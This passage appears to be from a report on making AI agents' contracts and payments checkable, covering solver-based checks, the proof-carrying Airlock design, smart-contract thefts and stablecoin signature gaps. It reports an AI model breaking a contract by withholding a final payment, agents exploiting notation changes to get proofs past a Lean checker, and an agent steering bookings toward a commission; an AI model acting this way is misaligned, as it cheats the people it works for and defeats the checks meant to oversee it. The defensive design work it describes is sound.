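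| Conditions in the contract | Can a program always decide? |
|---|---|
| Adding and comparing amounts | Yes |
| Multiplying unknown whole numbers, each with an upper limit | Yes, but it may take too long |
| Multiplying unknown whole numbers without limits | No |
| Rules written as arbitrary programs with loops | No |

The broadband total contains p × (1 + r), a product of two unknowns. A larger rise never makes the contract cheaper, so it is enough to test the largest rise, r = 3%. This removes the product, and the formula becomes 12.18p + s.

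The designers of Cedar avoided undecidable questions by restricting the language. Cedar has no loops, and its rules can't make general statements about all items of some type. An early method of translating the rules for a solver needed such statements, which caused the solver to time out or return "unknown". The designers replaced each general statement with separate ones about the particular items that the rules mention. Comparing two whole sets of rules then took roughly 45 to 134 milliseconds in their tests. A contract template can similarly restrict its wording so that a program can always check the result.

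Some decidable problems can usually be solved quickly in practice, even though their worst cases are very slow. The access rules that Backes and colleagues studied contain text patterns, such as "any file whose name starts with Exam", and checking them could take any known method exponentially long in the worst case. The solvers still answered 99% of real questions in less than 160 milliseconds. By 2022, AWS was running a billion solver queries a day.

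The remaining cases are hard to predict. Rungta (2022), in *A billion SMT queries a day*, explains that two questions with almost the same wording can take very different amounts of time to answer. AWS therefore runs several solvers at once and uses the first answer. It also tested a new version of one solver on about 15,000 queries, with a 30-second limit for each. The new version solved some queries that the old one could not, but timed out on others that the old one had solved.

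If AWS cannot establish in time that a customer's stored files are private, it treats them as public and blocks access. A contract check should likewise treat a timeout as a failure. Otherwise, a supplier could get bad terms approved by making the contract too complicated to check. Some good contracts will also fail, so the agent needs enough time before an offer lapses to simplify the wording or ask the user.

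Checks over future events can grow too large if the program lists every possible state, which *A Survey of Smart Contract Formal Specification and Verification* (2020) calls the state explosion problem. A 12-month broadband contract with four possible statuses and a running total of up to €480, counted in cents, has about 2.3 million states. Two such contracts together have more than five trillion. Solvers often do better because they can treat the total as one unknown amount instead of listing its values. People can also simplify the model by leaving out details that don't affect the limits.

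### After a failed check

A failed check should stop the agent from accepting, but it need not end the negotiation. The right response depends on what failed:

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| A value is outside a limit | The agent proposes a different value |
| The supplier's discretion has no limit | The agent asks for a cap or a free exit |
| A clause needs the user's consent | The agent asks the user |
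| The solver runs out of time | The agent simplifies the wording or asks the user |
| The supplier will not change an unacceptable term | The agent refuses |

An agent can repair a draft more easily if a failed check returns the counterexample, such as "At €38.83 with a 3% rise and a €20 fee, the total is €492.95", instead of only "Check failed". The agent can then work out whether to change the price, the fee or the rise.

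Vatsa and colleagues tested such feedback on 100 tasks in which GPT-5.5 had to write access rules. It succeeded on 85 with one attempt and on 84 when it was also shown the exact targets, although its failed rules then broke far fewer of the checks. When it could try again with the checking tools' own error messages, it succeeded on 94. It solved all 100 when the system also told it whether to tighten or loosen the rules. Negotiation is harder because the supplier must also accept the repair.

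If a check fails, the agent must not change the mandate to make it pass. AutoCedar keeps the target fixed while the model works and sends any suspected mistake in the target back to a reviewer. The broadband user could be asked, "This contract could cost €492.95, which is €12.95 over your limit. Do you want to accept it anyway?" If the user agrees, they should sign a closed mandate for that one contract, so that the general limit stays at €480 for any other offer.

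If the user doesn't answer before the offer expires, the agent should refuse it. The user may lose a good deal, but they can usually look for another one, whereas leaving a binding contract may cost money.

### What a refusal reveals

The counterexample that helps the agent would also help the supplier. If the agent passes on the message "€12.95 over the limit", the supplier can subtract that amount from the total and learn that the limit is €480.

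Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a limit. Suppose the supplier knows that the monthly limit is between €20 and €60, and the agent will say whether a given draft passes. The supplier asks about €40, then about €30 or €50 depending on the answer, and so on. Each answer halves the range, so 12 answers are enough to find the limit to the cent. An agent should therefore never tell the supplier that a draft would pass unless it is ready to accept that draft.

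The checking program that Albayaydh and Zhao placed between two agents avoids part of this problem. It returns a faulty message to its sender before the other side sees it, so a failed draft reveals nothing. However, their message format requires an agent to give a reason code when it rejects an offer and leaves. The supplier would learn from an "over budget" code that price was the obstacle, so it is safer to use the same code for every refusal.

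Even if the user's agent doesn't give the reason, a supplier's agent can estimate the user's limit from the prices the user's agent offers. Agents had to estimate their counterparty's limit this way in the tests by Zhang and colleagues.

The user can also keep the exact limit from their own agent. A separate program holds the mandate and reports only that a draft's total is too high. The agent bargains towards a lower target, such as €440. It can't quote a figure it has never seen, even if a hidden instruction tricks it, but it will probably need more attempts to find an acceptable contract. The program should also cap the number of drafts it tests, because an agent, like a supplier, can find the limit by repeatedly halving the range of possible totals.

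Testing a whole template in advance can also leak the limits. If the user asks the supplier to restrict its template to a price of €38.83, a rise of 3% and a fee of €7.05, the supplier can work out the user's limits of €40 and €480. To avoid this, the user's side can leave the supplier's template unchanged and apply the narrower limits to its own agent, which then rejects anything outside them.

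## Requiring a proof for each action the agent takes

An agent can sign an acceptable contract and still carry it out wrongly. It might pay the wrong account, book the wrong nights or email a passport to a fraudster. It might also break the contract for gain, as GPT-5.6-Sol did in the catering tests when it withheld the last payment. Checking the contract's terms cannot prevent these failures, because they happen after both sides have accepted the terms.

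Ciliberto and colleagues propose a framework, Proof-Carrying Contracts (PC2), that checks each action an agent takes under a contract. The parties write down in a formal language what must stay true while the agent works. The agent acts through tool calls, which are requests to pay, book, send or look something up, and it attaches a mathematical proof to each one. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof shows that the call complies with the contract.

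### Proof-carrying code

The idea comes from operating systems. A program that inspects network traffic runs fastest inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, but a faulty program there can damage everything else on the machine. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, made the program's author prove that the code was safe:

1. The kernel's designers publish a safety policy, for example that the program may write only to a small area of memory set aside for it.
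2. A fixed procedure turns the code and the policy into a logical statement. If the statement is true, the code obeys the policy.
3. The author finds a proof of the statement and sends it along with the code.
4. The kernel works out the statement again from the code it received, checks the proof, and runs the code if the proof is valid.

If someone changes the code or the proof in transit, either the check fails or the changed code is still safe. A digital signature gives weaker assurance. Necula points out in *Proof-Carrying Code* that a signature shows that a trusted person produced the code, but trusted people make mistakes and sometimes act maliciously.

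Necula and Lee's simple theorem prover took about 5 to 10 seconds to find a proof for each program, while checking the proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds. Many problems are harder to solve than to check. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some trial and error, but one multiplication confirms that 83 × 97 is right. Finding a proof means searching a huge number of possible steps. A finished proof lists its steps, so a checker only has to confirm that each one follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Very long proofs can still be slow to check. A checker can even handle proofs of kinds of statements that no program can decide in every case.

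The checker can also be small, which makes it easier to trust. PC2 uses Lean, a programming language and proof assistant in which a small trusted kernel checks proofs from untrusted sources (Subramanian, *Lean*, 2026). AI agents can supply such proofs by trial and error. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), when the proof assistant Coq rejects a faulty proof, the agent receives the failing step and the error message, then tries again until Coq accepts a proof or the attempts run out.

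### The travel contract

The main example in PC2 is a family whose agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The family cannot inspect the agency's agent. The two sides agree on these terms:

| Part of the contract | Content |
|---|---|
| Budget | At most €2,000 in commitments, including fees |
| Passport | Goes only to the designated consulate |
| Hotels | Every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10 |
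| Agency's fee | €300, which the Airlock holds in escrow until the work is done |
| Goal | Confirmed bookings for all three nights and a granted visa |
| Refund | The family gets the €300 back if the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass |

The parties can't use a formula to determine whether a hotel is good, so they appoint an expert, in this case an AI model that uses a fixed prompt to rate hotels from photos and reviews. Its verdict counts as the truth under the contract. The Airlock takes custody of the passport and the €300 before work starts.

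The first three terms must hold at every moment. If x stands for the records of the task, they become

B(x) ⇔ x.spent ≤ 2000 ∧ x.discl ⊆ {consulate} ∧ x.rating(h) ≥ 7 for every booked hotel h.

Here x.spent is the money committed so far, and x.discl is the set of recipients to whom the passport has gone.

### What the agent has to prove

The contract comes with a model of each tool, which describes everything that could happen during a call. If the agent asks for a room at up to €900, the hotel might confirm, refuse or never answer. The model also includes changes that the call doesn't cause, such as the arrival of an email.

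A state s describes the relevant facts at one moment, such as the money committed and the hotels booked. C(s) means that s satisfies the contract. D(i, s, s′) means that a call with input i, starting in state s, could pass through state s′. The call is admissible in s if

(there is an s′ with D(i, s, s′)) and (for every s′, D(i, s, s′) ⇒ C(s′)).

The first condition excludes calls that the model doesn't cover. The second requires every state the call could produce, including intermediate states, to satisfy the contract. Without the first condition, a call with no modelled outcomes would pass the second automatically, just as a template that permits no contracts passes a search for bad ones.

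The agent may see only part of the state, its view v. The statement it has to prove, called the obligation, is therefore

Obl(i, v) ⇔ for every active state s: (View(s) = v and C(s)) ⇒ the call is admissible in s.

A state is active while the contract is running. The call must be safe in every situation that fits what the agent can see. If the agent knew only that the family had committed between €1,000 and €1,150, it would have to assume €1,150, so it could book a room for at most €850.

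The Airlock writes the obligation itself so that an agent can't replace it with something trivially true and prove that instead. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a case in which AI agents exploited changes of notation in this way to get proofs past a Lean submission system. Other systems for AI-written proofs guard against the same trick. *ProsaBuddy* (2026) compares the submitted file with the original and rejects changes outside the proof, except for imports from trusted libraries. *SafeVerify* checks that a Lean file matches its specification and adds no axioms, since an agent can prove anything if it can add its own assumptions.

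### A booking that passes and an email that fails

The agency's agent first tries to book the Hotel Belvedere for €260 because the hotel pays the agency a commission. The expert hasn't rated the Belvedere, so the obligation is false and no valid proof exists. The agent asks for a rating and gets a 5. It asks again, but the Airlock has recorded the first answer and returns the same 5.

The agent then finds the Hotel Aurora, which the expert rates 8, and asks to book the first night for up to €900. It can prove all three clauses:

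- **Budget:** nothing is committed yet, and 0 + 900 ≤ 2,000.
- **Hotel:** 8 ≥ 7.
- **Passport:** a booking sends the passport to nobody.

These facts hold whether the hotel accepts or refuses, so the Airlock runs the call.

Later the agent downloads an email that claims to come from the visa office and asks for the passport to be sent to x@visa.io. The agent is fooled and requests a call to send it. The Airlock refuses the call because one possible outcome is that x@visa.io, which isn't the consulate's address, receives the passport. It can do this without detecting that the email is fraudulent. The agent also can't paste the passport into another message, because the Airlock holds the file and hides its contents from the agent.

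The same mechanism controls the agency's fee. The payment tool has the goal as a precondition, so the agent's first request, made while the visa is pending, fails. Once the agent has booked all three nights and the consulate has granted the visa, the agent proves that the goal is met, and the Airlock releases the €300 without asking the family. This protects the agency from a client who won't pay for finished work.

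The contract still gives the agency some discretion. If the expert had given the Belvedere a 7, the agent could have booked it for the commission even if a better hotel was available. The goal also requires only that the family have a hotel each night, so booking three hotels in three different cities would earn the fee. The family would have to notice this before signing.

### Between one call and the next

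Prices and bookings can change while the agent prepares a proof, so the Airlock runs its own control step between calls. This step can wait, correct a problem or end the contract. The agent chooses how many control steps its proof should allow for, and must prove that the call is still safe after any number of steps up to that limit. If more steps pass before the call can run, the request expires.

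Ciliberto and colleagues show how control works with an agent that rents cloud computers. Suppose the budget is €1,000, the running jobs cost €60 an hour, and stopping them takes up to half an hour. Let b be the bill so far, r the hourly cost and h the time still needed to stop the jobs. The contract requires

b + r × h ≤ 1,000,

so there is always enough money left for the shutdown. Suppose also that each wait lasts one hour. At a bill of €900, waiting is safe, because another hour plus the shutdown brings the bill to at most 900 + 60 × 1.5 = €990. An hour later the bill is €960, and a second wait could bring it to €1,050. The control step stops the jobs instead, and the final bill is at most €990.

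### The theorems and their assumptions

To connect the Airlock's records with real events, let w be the actual state of the world. ρ(w, s) means that s describes w correctly, and Safe(w) means that the things the parties want to protect are in fact safe. The guarantees rest on seven assumptions:

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| A1 Sound checking | Any statement whose proof the checker accepts is true |
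| A2 Coverage | Every state that a permitted call can really reach is in the tool's model |
| A3 Control | The contract starts in a state that satisfies C, and control steps preserve C |
| A4 Execution | The Airlock follows its algorithm and runs exactly the call it checked |
| A5 Fidelity | ρ(w, s) holds at the start and remains true |
| A6 Adequacy | ρ(w, s) and C(s) together imply Safe(w), and the recorded goal implies the real one |
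| A7 Isolation | The agent can affect the world and the records only through the Airlock |

The first theorem uses A1 to A4 to show that C(s(τ)) holds at every time τ from the start of the contract until it closes. The proof is by induction. The contract starts in a state that satisfies C, and control steps preserve C. A call runs only if its proof is valid, so every outcome in the model satisfies C, and by A2 the real outcome is one of those in the model. The argument doesn't depend on how the agent chose its calls, so the theorem holds even if the agent is trying to cheat.

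A second theorem concerns the end of the contract. A contract like the family's ends in at most one of three ways:

- It is void if the conditions for starting were not met.
- It is settled if the agent proved the goal and the Airlock carried out the agreed payment.
- It is terminated if a control step found a reason to stop, such as the deadline, and carried out the agreed refund.

If A5 and A6 also hold, Safe(w(τ)) holds throughout, so the guarantee covers the world as well as the records. Under A7, developers can establish A2 and A5 once, by studying the tools with no agent running, and apply the result to every agent. If the contract has a deadline, the Airlock starts the settlement or the refund by then, although the money may arrive later.

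None of the theorems guarantees that the family will get a trip. If the agent finds no suitable hotel, or no proof, it can't book one, and the family gets its €300 back.

### What exists so far

Ciliberto and colleagues wrote the definitions and proofs in Lean 4, which checked them. Their code repository links these proofs to the results in the paper and lists the assumptions behind each. This makes an error in the reasoning from the assumptions to the guarantees unlikely. The proofs can't show that a particular Airlock, hotel or payment service satisfies the assumptions.

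The repository also documents an implementation of the Airlock's loop and checker, but the researchers report no trial or benchmark. The travel session is an illustration with schematic proofs, so there is no evidence yet of how often agents would find their proofs in time or how many harmless bookings the Airlock would block. The researchers recommend measuring both and reporting completed tasks alongside violations, because a system could avoid violations by refusing every action.

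Necula and Lee ran their system mainly on short network filters, but also on some programs with loops. Proofs about hotels and visas have to allow for outside services that change while the agent works. But AI systems are now far better at finding proofs than anything available in 1996, and many of the proofs a contract needs are simple arithmetic.

### Fixed rules instead of proofs

A policy engine, such as the AWS gateway that checks actions against Cedar rules, decides each call by itself and needs no proof from the agent. Suppose its rule for the family's trip allows at most €600 a night, so that three nights cost at most €1,800 of the €2,000 budget. The rule would refuse a first night at €900 even if the next two cost €500 each, for a total of €1,900. PC2 allows all three bookings because the agent can prove each time that the total stays within the budget.

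A better rule would add the price of each new booking to the money already committed and compare the sum with €2,000, and it would accept the same three bookings. Every clause of the travel contract is a simple comparison, so a good policy engine with access to the records could enforce all of them. The example therefore doesn't show why anyone would need PC2, although it does show how PC2 works.

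The case for PC2 is stronger when the right rule is hard to find. For the cloud computers, a programmer might write "start no new jobs once the bill reaches €1,000". Even if a policy engine enforces that rule perfectly, the bill will go over the limit because the old jobs keep running. If the parties made the same mistake in PC2 and required only b ≤ 1,000, they couldn't prove assumption A3, since no control step can stop the jobs for free once the bill is at the limit. The Airlock would not start the contract, so the parties would discover the mistake before spending anything.

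Ciliberto and colleagues also prove that no safe rule can be more permissive than the obligation. If a rule G lets through only calls that are safe given the agent's view and the tool models, then

G(call, v) ⇒ Obl(call, v).

PC2 can allow every call that a safe policy engine allows, and sometimes more. If no program can decide the obligations in general, any safe rule that a program can apply must refuse some safe calls. In practice, the agent benefits only if it finds the proof before the request expires, whereas a policy engine such as Cedar decides in microseconds. A policy engine is the more sensible choice for enforcing a budget and a list of approved recipients.

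Two related designs fall between these approaches. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) also uses Lean to check each action, but only against conditions that a program can decide. It checks one condition before the action and another afterwards, so an email, for example, has already been sent by the time of the second check. *Agent Contracts* (2026) gives agents budgets and deadlines, and ends the task automatically when an agent violates them. This stops later calls but doesn't prevent a single call from overspending. PC2 addresses that problem by requiring the proof to cover every moment of the call.

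### When the records are wrong

A valid proof can rest on a false model. If a room costs at most €900 in the model of the booking tool, but the hotel later adds a €40 city tax, the Airlock will approve the booking and record less than the family pays. The family can then go over €2,000 even though every proof was valid.

The Airlock can prevent some of these errors by recording money before anyone can spend it. For each payment j, it first enters a reservation rⱼ in its ledger and only then asks the payment provider for a single-use card with a limit uⱼ. If aⱼ is the amount the merchant actually charges, then

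aⱼ ≤ uⱼ ≤ rⱼ.

Adding up all payments shows that the total charged never exceeds the total reserved, which the contract keeps at or below €2,000. The reservations also cover charges that arrive after the contract closes.

This works only if the provider enforces its card limits. If it allows charges 10% above the limit, the Airlock has to reserve the extra 10% too. Bookings also depend on outsiders. The Airlock can verify that a confirmation came from the booking service, but the hotel may still give the room to someone else.

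Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that the parties record, for each assumption, who is responsible for it and what happens if it fails. The payment provider might be responsible for the card limits, and a deposit or insurance might cover a breach. That decides who pays for the loss, but the family could still be left without a room.

### An agent with another way out

If the agent has its own copy of the credit card number or a second login to the email account, it can act without any proof. The Airlock therefore runs the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment without access to the Airlock's files or passwords. Both parties can use remote attestation to confirm which software is running. The computer's hardware supports a statement about the software that the other side can check, so both parties have to trust that hardware as well.

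Most agents rely on a language model that runs on another company's servers, so the sandbox usually needs a connection to that company, which may receive everything the agent sees. In the travel contract, the passport's contents stay hidden, but the family's emails and travel dates don't. If those are confidential, the parties need a model that runs on a machine they control or in a protected computing environment.

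Isolation restrains only the agent inside the Airlock. In the broadband example, an Airlock could stop the user's agent from accepting a contract that breaks the mandate, or from paying more than €40 in a month. Like a smart contract, it couldn't stop the supplier from selling browsing data.

### An expert whose verdict counts as true

The proof for the Hotel Aurora shows that the expert gave it an 8, which the family has agreed to treat as proof of quality. Because the prompt is fixed and the answer is recorded, the agent cannot keep asking until it gets a higher rating. But a hotel could write its description to score well with the model, or an agency could choose flattering photos. The parties can specify which evidence the expert receives and, before signing, test the expert on borderline and misleading cases. These precautions make manipulation harder, but the family can only learn from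 experience whether the ratings match its taste.

### The cost of writing the contract

For a single three-night trip, writing the clauses, the tool models, the control step and the evidence for the assumptions would cost far more than the €300 fee. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore propose capability modules, reusable packages that contain tools for one service with their models and proofs. A developer could prove once that a payment routine always makes the reservation first, and thousands of contracts with different budgets could rely on that proof. When a contract combines modules, someone must still check that they don't interfere with each other, for instance that a booking can't alter the payment ledger.

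An AI agent acting as a "formalizer" could also help with the drafting by turning the family's wishes into clauses, explaining the clauses in ordinary language and looking for absurd trips that satisfy them, such as a flight to one city and a hotel in another. Nobody has tested how many such gaps a formalizer would find for PC2.

The current theory covers one agent working under one contract. Two broadband contracts at €465 each could therefore both stay within budget but together cost the family too much. Shared resources and subcontracts are left to a second paper.

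## What smart contracts teach about agreements enforced by code

A smart contract pays out as soon as its conditions hold, and no bank or court has to approve the payment. People have used them for about ten years, sometimes with billions of dollars at stake. The largest losses show which checks an agreement needs when code carries it out.

### The DAO: code that ran as written

The DAO was an investment fund in the form of a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain. Members paid in ether, Ethereum's currency, and voted on how to invest it. A member who disagreed with the majority could leave with a proportional share. Osterrieder (2025) explains that this exit was meant to protect minority investors.

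On 17 June 2016, someone used the exit to take 3.6 million ether, around a third of the fund, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. The loss was roughly $60 million. Fortune's *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* (2026) compares the flaw to a cash machine that pays out before deducting the money from the account. The attacker withdrew money repeatedly before the balance changed.

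The code permitted all those withdrawals. The fund's designers intended to let members withdraw only their own share, but no test had confirmed that the code enforced this rule when withdrawals overlapped. The remedy is to reserve the money first, as with two purchasing agents who share a budget.

Security researchers had published a warning on 9 June, as Osterrieder recounts, but nobody could patch a contract that was already running. Comparing code with itself cannot reveal this kind of mistake, so an agreement between agents needs a separate statement of what its code is meant to do.

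### Bybit: signers who saw a different transaction

In February 2025, North Korea stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, according to the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025). Bybit kept the money in a wallet that released funds only after at least three people approved the transaction. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, explain that the attackers altered what the approvers saw on their screens, tricking them into approving a transaction that gave the money away.

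The signatures were genuine, but requiring three of them helped little. Three signers who each independently miss a bad transaction 10% of the time will all miss it in only 1 of 1,000 cases. But if they all rely on the same false screen, they are likely to make the same mistake.

The signers could also have used their hardware devices as a second source, but Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that they approved without verifying the full details there. AP2's trusted surface is meant to give users a similar independent view of a mandate.

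Bybit's loss was the largest of its kind until October 2026, when thieves took $6.3 billion from another exchange, Binance. The Straits Times' *Gone in 20 minutes, how the biggest heist in crypto history unfolded* (2026) describes an attack on Binance's signing system. According to Donnelly's *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (2026), Binance's own systems signed the transactions that the attacker had written, and nobody stole the keys.

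Exchanges keep some wallets that pay out without human approval so that customers can withdraw quickly. An AI agent with its own signing key works in much the same way, so it needs enforced limits on recipients, amounts and the number of payments per hour.

### Balancer: proofs of the wrong properties

Balancer is an exchange made of smart contracts. Its users put tokens into shared pools, and traders swap one token for another. In November 2025, attackers drained an estimated $128 million from Balancer (The Block, *Balancer Labs to shut down after $128 million exploit*, 2026). Four firms had audited the code, and there were formal proofs about the pools.

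The cause was a rounding error in Balancer's code that favoured the trader. Suppose a program multiplies amounts by 1.05 and drops any fraction of a cent. On €1,000, this costs at most one cent. On 10 cents, the result should be 10.5 cents but the program gives 10, so the whole 5% increase disappears. The attackers made the error large compared with the amounts in the pool, then repeated it many times.

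Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) is unusually open about why the firm's own proofs from 2022 had not helped. Certora had proved two properties and, after the theft, identified two others that would have exposed the flaw:

| Proved in 2022 | Missing |
|---|---|
| Users' shares in a pool never add up to more than the total number of shares | Swapping one token for another and back never leaves a trader with more than before |
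| Nobody can create new shares without adding assets to the pool | No action by a user lowers the value of a share |

The properties in the left column don't limit what a trader can gain from a series of swaps. Certora had also simplified some of the pool's arithmetic to make the proofs manageable, which can hide small rounding errors. A better prover would not have found the flaw unless someone had thought to check swaps.

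The audits left gaps. In October 2021, the audit firm Trail of Bits reported a rounding problem in a related type of pool but could not determine whether anyone could exploit it. A year later, it reviewed the pools that attackers eventually drained. The firm's *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) acknowledges that this review did not cover the library that did the arithmetic.

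Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), of the audit firm OpenZeppelin, point out that their firm audited only earlier pools, in which the rounding was harmless. According to a comment in the code, the rounding would stay harmless only if nobody replaced a certain function, but the designers of the newer pools replaced it.

A warning like that should be written as an automatic test that fails when someone makes the change. Agents that reuse clauses from a library face the same risk, because a clause that a lawyer approved in one contract may depend on a definition that the next contract changes. An auditor's report should therefore identify the exact version it covers, ideally by hash, and list what the auditor did not check.

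### KelpDAO: correct code with false information

A blockchain program cannot observe the outside world. If a contract pays the broadband supplier only in months when the line was fast enough, somebody has to measure the speed and report it to the contract. Developers call the source of this data an oracle. If the oracle is the supplier's own meter, the contract relies on the supplier's report to decide whether to pay the supplier.

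In April 2026, a contract operated by the cryptocurrency project KelpDAO released tokens worth about $292 million because it accepted a false message. The contract was part of a bridge, which holds tokens on one blockchain and releases them when it receives a message from another. KelpDAO had set the contract to require only one verifier, run by the company LayerZero, to confirm that each message was real. According to LayerZero, attackers got into its systems and fed the verifier false data, and the verifier then signed a forged message.

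Runtime Verification's *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026) says the contract "did exactly what it was designed to do". The missing check was a second, independent verifier. KelpDAO had paid for audits, but the number of verifiers was a setting rather than part of the code. OpenZeppelin's *Lessons from KelpDAO Hack* notes that smart-contract audits do not typically examine how a project configures other companies' services, or what happens if attackers compromise those services.

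Runtime Verification recommends listing every party a system relies on and working out what could happen if each one were dishonest. The company sells this kind of analysis, but the exercise takes little work for a small contract. For the broadband contract, the list might include the speed meter, the price index in the supplier's tariff and the company that holds the user's money.

Extra sources help only if they can fail separately. Suppose the contract uses the middle of three speed readings. One false reading can't push the result above or below both honest ones, so a supplier would have to corrupt two meters. But if all three meters get their data from the same server, the supplier has to corrupt only that server. A daily limit on how much the contract may release reduces the loss even if every source is wrong.

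### What a payment signature permits

The contracts in these cases held large sums for many people. A payment by a single user's agent raises a further problem, because the signature that authorises it may permit more than the mandate does. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) studies this authority gap for payments in stablecoins, which are blockchain tokens whose value is tied to an ordinary currency.

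Many of these payments use x402, a system from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. A website states its price, and the agent sends back a signed authorisation. Another company, the facilitator, submits the authorisation to the blockchain and pays the fee. The token contract, the program that records who owns the stablecoins, then checks the signature and moves the money. It checks the payment only against the fields the wallet signed, such as the payee, the amount and the expiry time. A mandate may also name the order and the facilitator, but the token contract never receives the mandate.

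You and colleagues define the gap in terms of histories, which are sequences of transactions. Let H(M) be the histories that the mandate M permits, and H(σ) the histories that somebody who obtains the signature σ could bring about. Then

authority gap = H(σ) \ H(M),

which means everything in H(σ) that is not in H(M). The gap is empty exactly when H(σ) is inside H(M), so this is a containment check on a signature instead of a contract.

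### Ten tokens in two payments

A common way to pay on a blockchain is to grant an allowance, which lets another account take tokens from the payer up to a certain amount. You et al. compare an allowance of ten tokens with a mandate for one payment of ten. The mandate permits only a single payment of ten or no payment. The allowance also permits two payments of five, which the mandate doesn't permit even though neither the individual payments nor their total exceeds ten.

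The gap is large even if the other account can take only whole tokens and always pays the right merchant. Under those limits, an allowance of ten tokens permits 1,024 different sequences of payments (including no payments), but the mandate permits only two of them.

Splitting a payment can matter, because a merchant that receives five tokens may treat the order as unpaid and keep them as a deposit. Combining payments is worse for the broadband user. An allowance of €480, meant for a year of monthly bills, lets the supplier take it all on the first day. The total is right, but the user can no longer withhold payment if the line stops working.

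### Twelve ways to pay, nine ways to go wrong

You and colleagues sorted violations into nine classes:

| Class | What happens |
|---|---|
| Payee | The money goes to someone other than the merchant |
| Single amount | One payment is larger than agreed |
| Total | All payments together exceed the agreed amount |
| Expiry | The payment takes place after the deadline |
| Submitter | Someone other than the chosen facilitator triggers the payment |
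| Order | The merchant's check accepts the payment for a different order at the same price |
| Blockchain | The payment takes place on another blockchain |
| Leftover authority | More payments remain possible after the agreed one |
| Revocation | The payment takes place after the payer has revoked it |

They then worked out which classes each of 12 payment configurations prevents. Some of the configurations are in use, and the researchers built others to isolate the effect of one feature. Permit2, in the table below, is a widely available contract that moves tokens when given a signature, but only after the payer has granted it an allowance.

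| Configuration | Violations it does not prevent |
|---|---|
| Unlimited allowance | Payee, single amount, total, expiry, order, leftover authority |
| Allowance for the exact amount (two versions) | Payee, expiry, order |
| Basic Permit2 transfer | Payee, order |
| Signed transfer, as x402 normally uses | Submitter, order |
| Permit2 in the style of x402 | Submitter, order |
| Signed transfer that only the payee can submit | Order |
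| Signed transfer containing a hash of the mandate | Submitter |
| Payee-only transfer containing a hash of the mandate | None |
| Permit2 with extra checks | None |
| Coinbase's Commerce Payments Protocol | None |
| MandateLock, the researchers' own contract | None |

All 12 block payments after a revocation, but only if the blockchain records the revocation before the payment. "None" refers only to the nine classes. The allowance example falls outside all nine, so "none" does not by itself prove that the gap is empty.

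To test the table, the researchers generated 300 mandates for each configuration. On local copies of the contracts' real code, they made one honest payment under each mandate and attempted one violation of each class. They left out two of the 108 combinations of configuration and violation class because the blockchain itself prevents them. The other 106 combinations gave 31,800 trials, and every result matched the table's prediction. All 3,600 honest payments went through correctly.

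The 31,800 attempts amount to only 106 checks, because all 300 attempts within each combination had the same outcome, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. The same people also wrote both the predictions and the attacks. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a cleverer attack might still work where one failed, so the claim that a configuration is safe depends on the researchers' analysis of the code.

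### How agents' payments are signed in practice

The researchers also sampled 26,653 real payments in USDC, a dollar stablecoin, made on Coinbase's Base blockchain between May and November 2026. At least 98.7% used a kind of signature that anyone who obtained it could have submitted. Coinbase's Commerce Payments Protocol, which prevents this, accounted for 0.5%.

The signature fixes the payee and the amount, so a stranger who submits it can't redirect the money. But if the stranger submits it before the real facilitator does, the facilitator's attempt fails, and the merchant may then refuse an order the user has paid for. Someone can also hold the signature back and use it later. The median signature was still valid for another 296 seconds when the payment took place, and 0.6% remained valid for more than 30 days after it.

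A buyer might also present one payment as proof for two orders at the same price. This works only against merchants that check only the payee and the amount. The researchers examined 2,674 payments made within short periods to see how often such a merchant could be confused. They found that 40.1% of these payments had another payment with the same payer, payee and amount and an overlapping validity period.

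These figures measure exposure. The study did not look for actual thefts or mix-ups. There was little to gain from them, since the median payment was about half a cent and 99% were below a dollar. A company that used the same signatures for €6,000 supply orders would have more reason to worry.

### Closing the gap with MandateLock

Every signature for this type of transfer contains a one-time number that prevents anyone from using it twice. The signer can choose the number freely, and x402 software normally picks it at random. You and colleagues use it to carry the hash of the mandate. Their contract, MandateLock, works as follows:

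1. A trusted program shows the mandate to the user, computes its hash, and signs a payment to MandateLock with the hash as the one-time number.
2. The facilitator sends the mandate and the signature to MandateLock.
3. MandateLock confirms that the sender is the chosen facilitator and that the time is within the permitted period. It then recomputes the hash from the mandate it received. If anyone has changed the mandate, the hash differs and the signature no longer fits.
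4. The token contract moves the money to MandateLock, which passes the exact amount on to the merchant in the same transaction and records the order.

In 12,000 further attempts, MandateLock rejected all 10,800 with an altered mandate. Of the 1,200 with an unaltered one, it accepted the 233 that came from a permitted sender at a permitted time. The researchers also prove that, under their assumptions, MandateLock leaves no gap. The proof covers split payments as well as the nine classes.

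With the extra step, a payment uses 25% more gas, the unit in which Ethereum-type blockchains charge for computation, than a transfer that only the payee can submit. At November 2026 prices, that came to $0.00018 per payment. Total fees would rise from 13% to 16% of the median payment in the sample, but the difference is negligible for a €38 broadband bill.

A more awkward drawback of MandateLock is that the user's wallet displays MandateLock's address as the recipient, because the money passes through it. In the researchers' test with MetaMask, a popular wallet, the approval screen showed neither the merchant nor the order. Users who get used to approving payments to an unfamiliar address are easier to deceive in the way Bybit's signers were. Wallets could solve this by adding a feature that recomputes the hash from the mandate and displays the merchant, amount and order.

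The proof relies on the program that shows and signs the mandate, and it does not cover whether the mandate matches the user's wishes or whether the merchant delivers. It also applies only to single payments of an exact amount. The broadband user could work within that limit by signing twelve payments in advance, each valid for a few days in its own month. For the offer with a €45 fee, the user would sign one payment of €77, five of €32 and six of €38, totalling €465. The supplier could not collect a price rise without a new signature, and it could not collect early, as it could with an allowance of €480.

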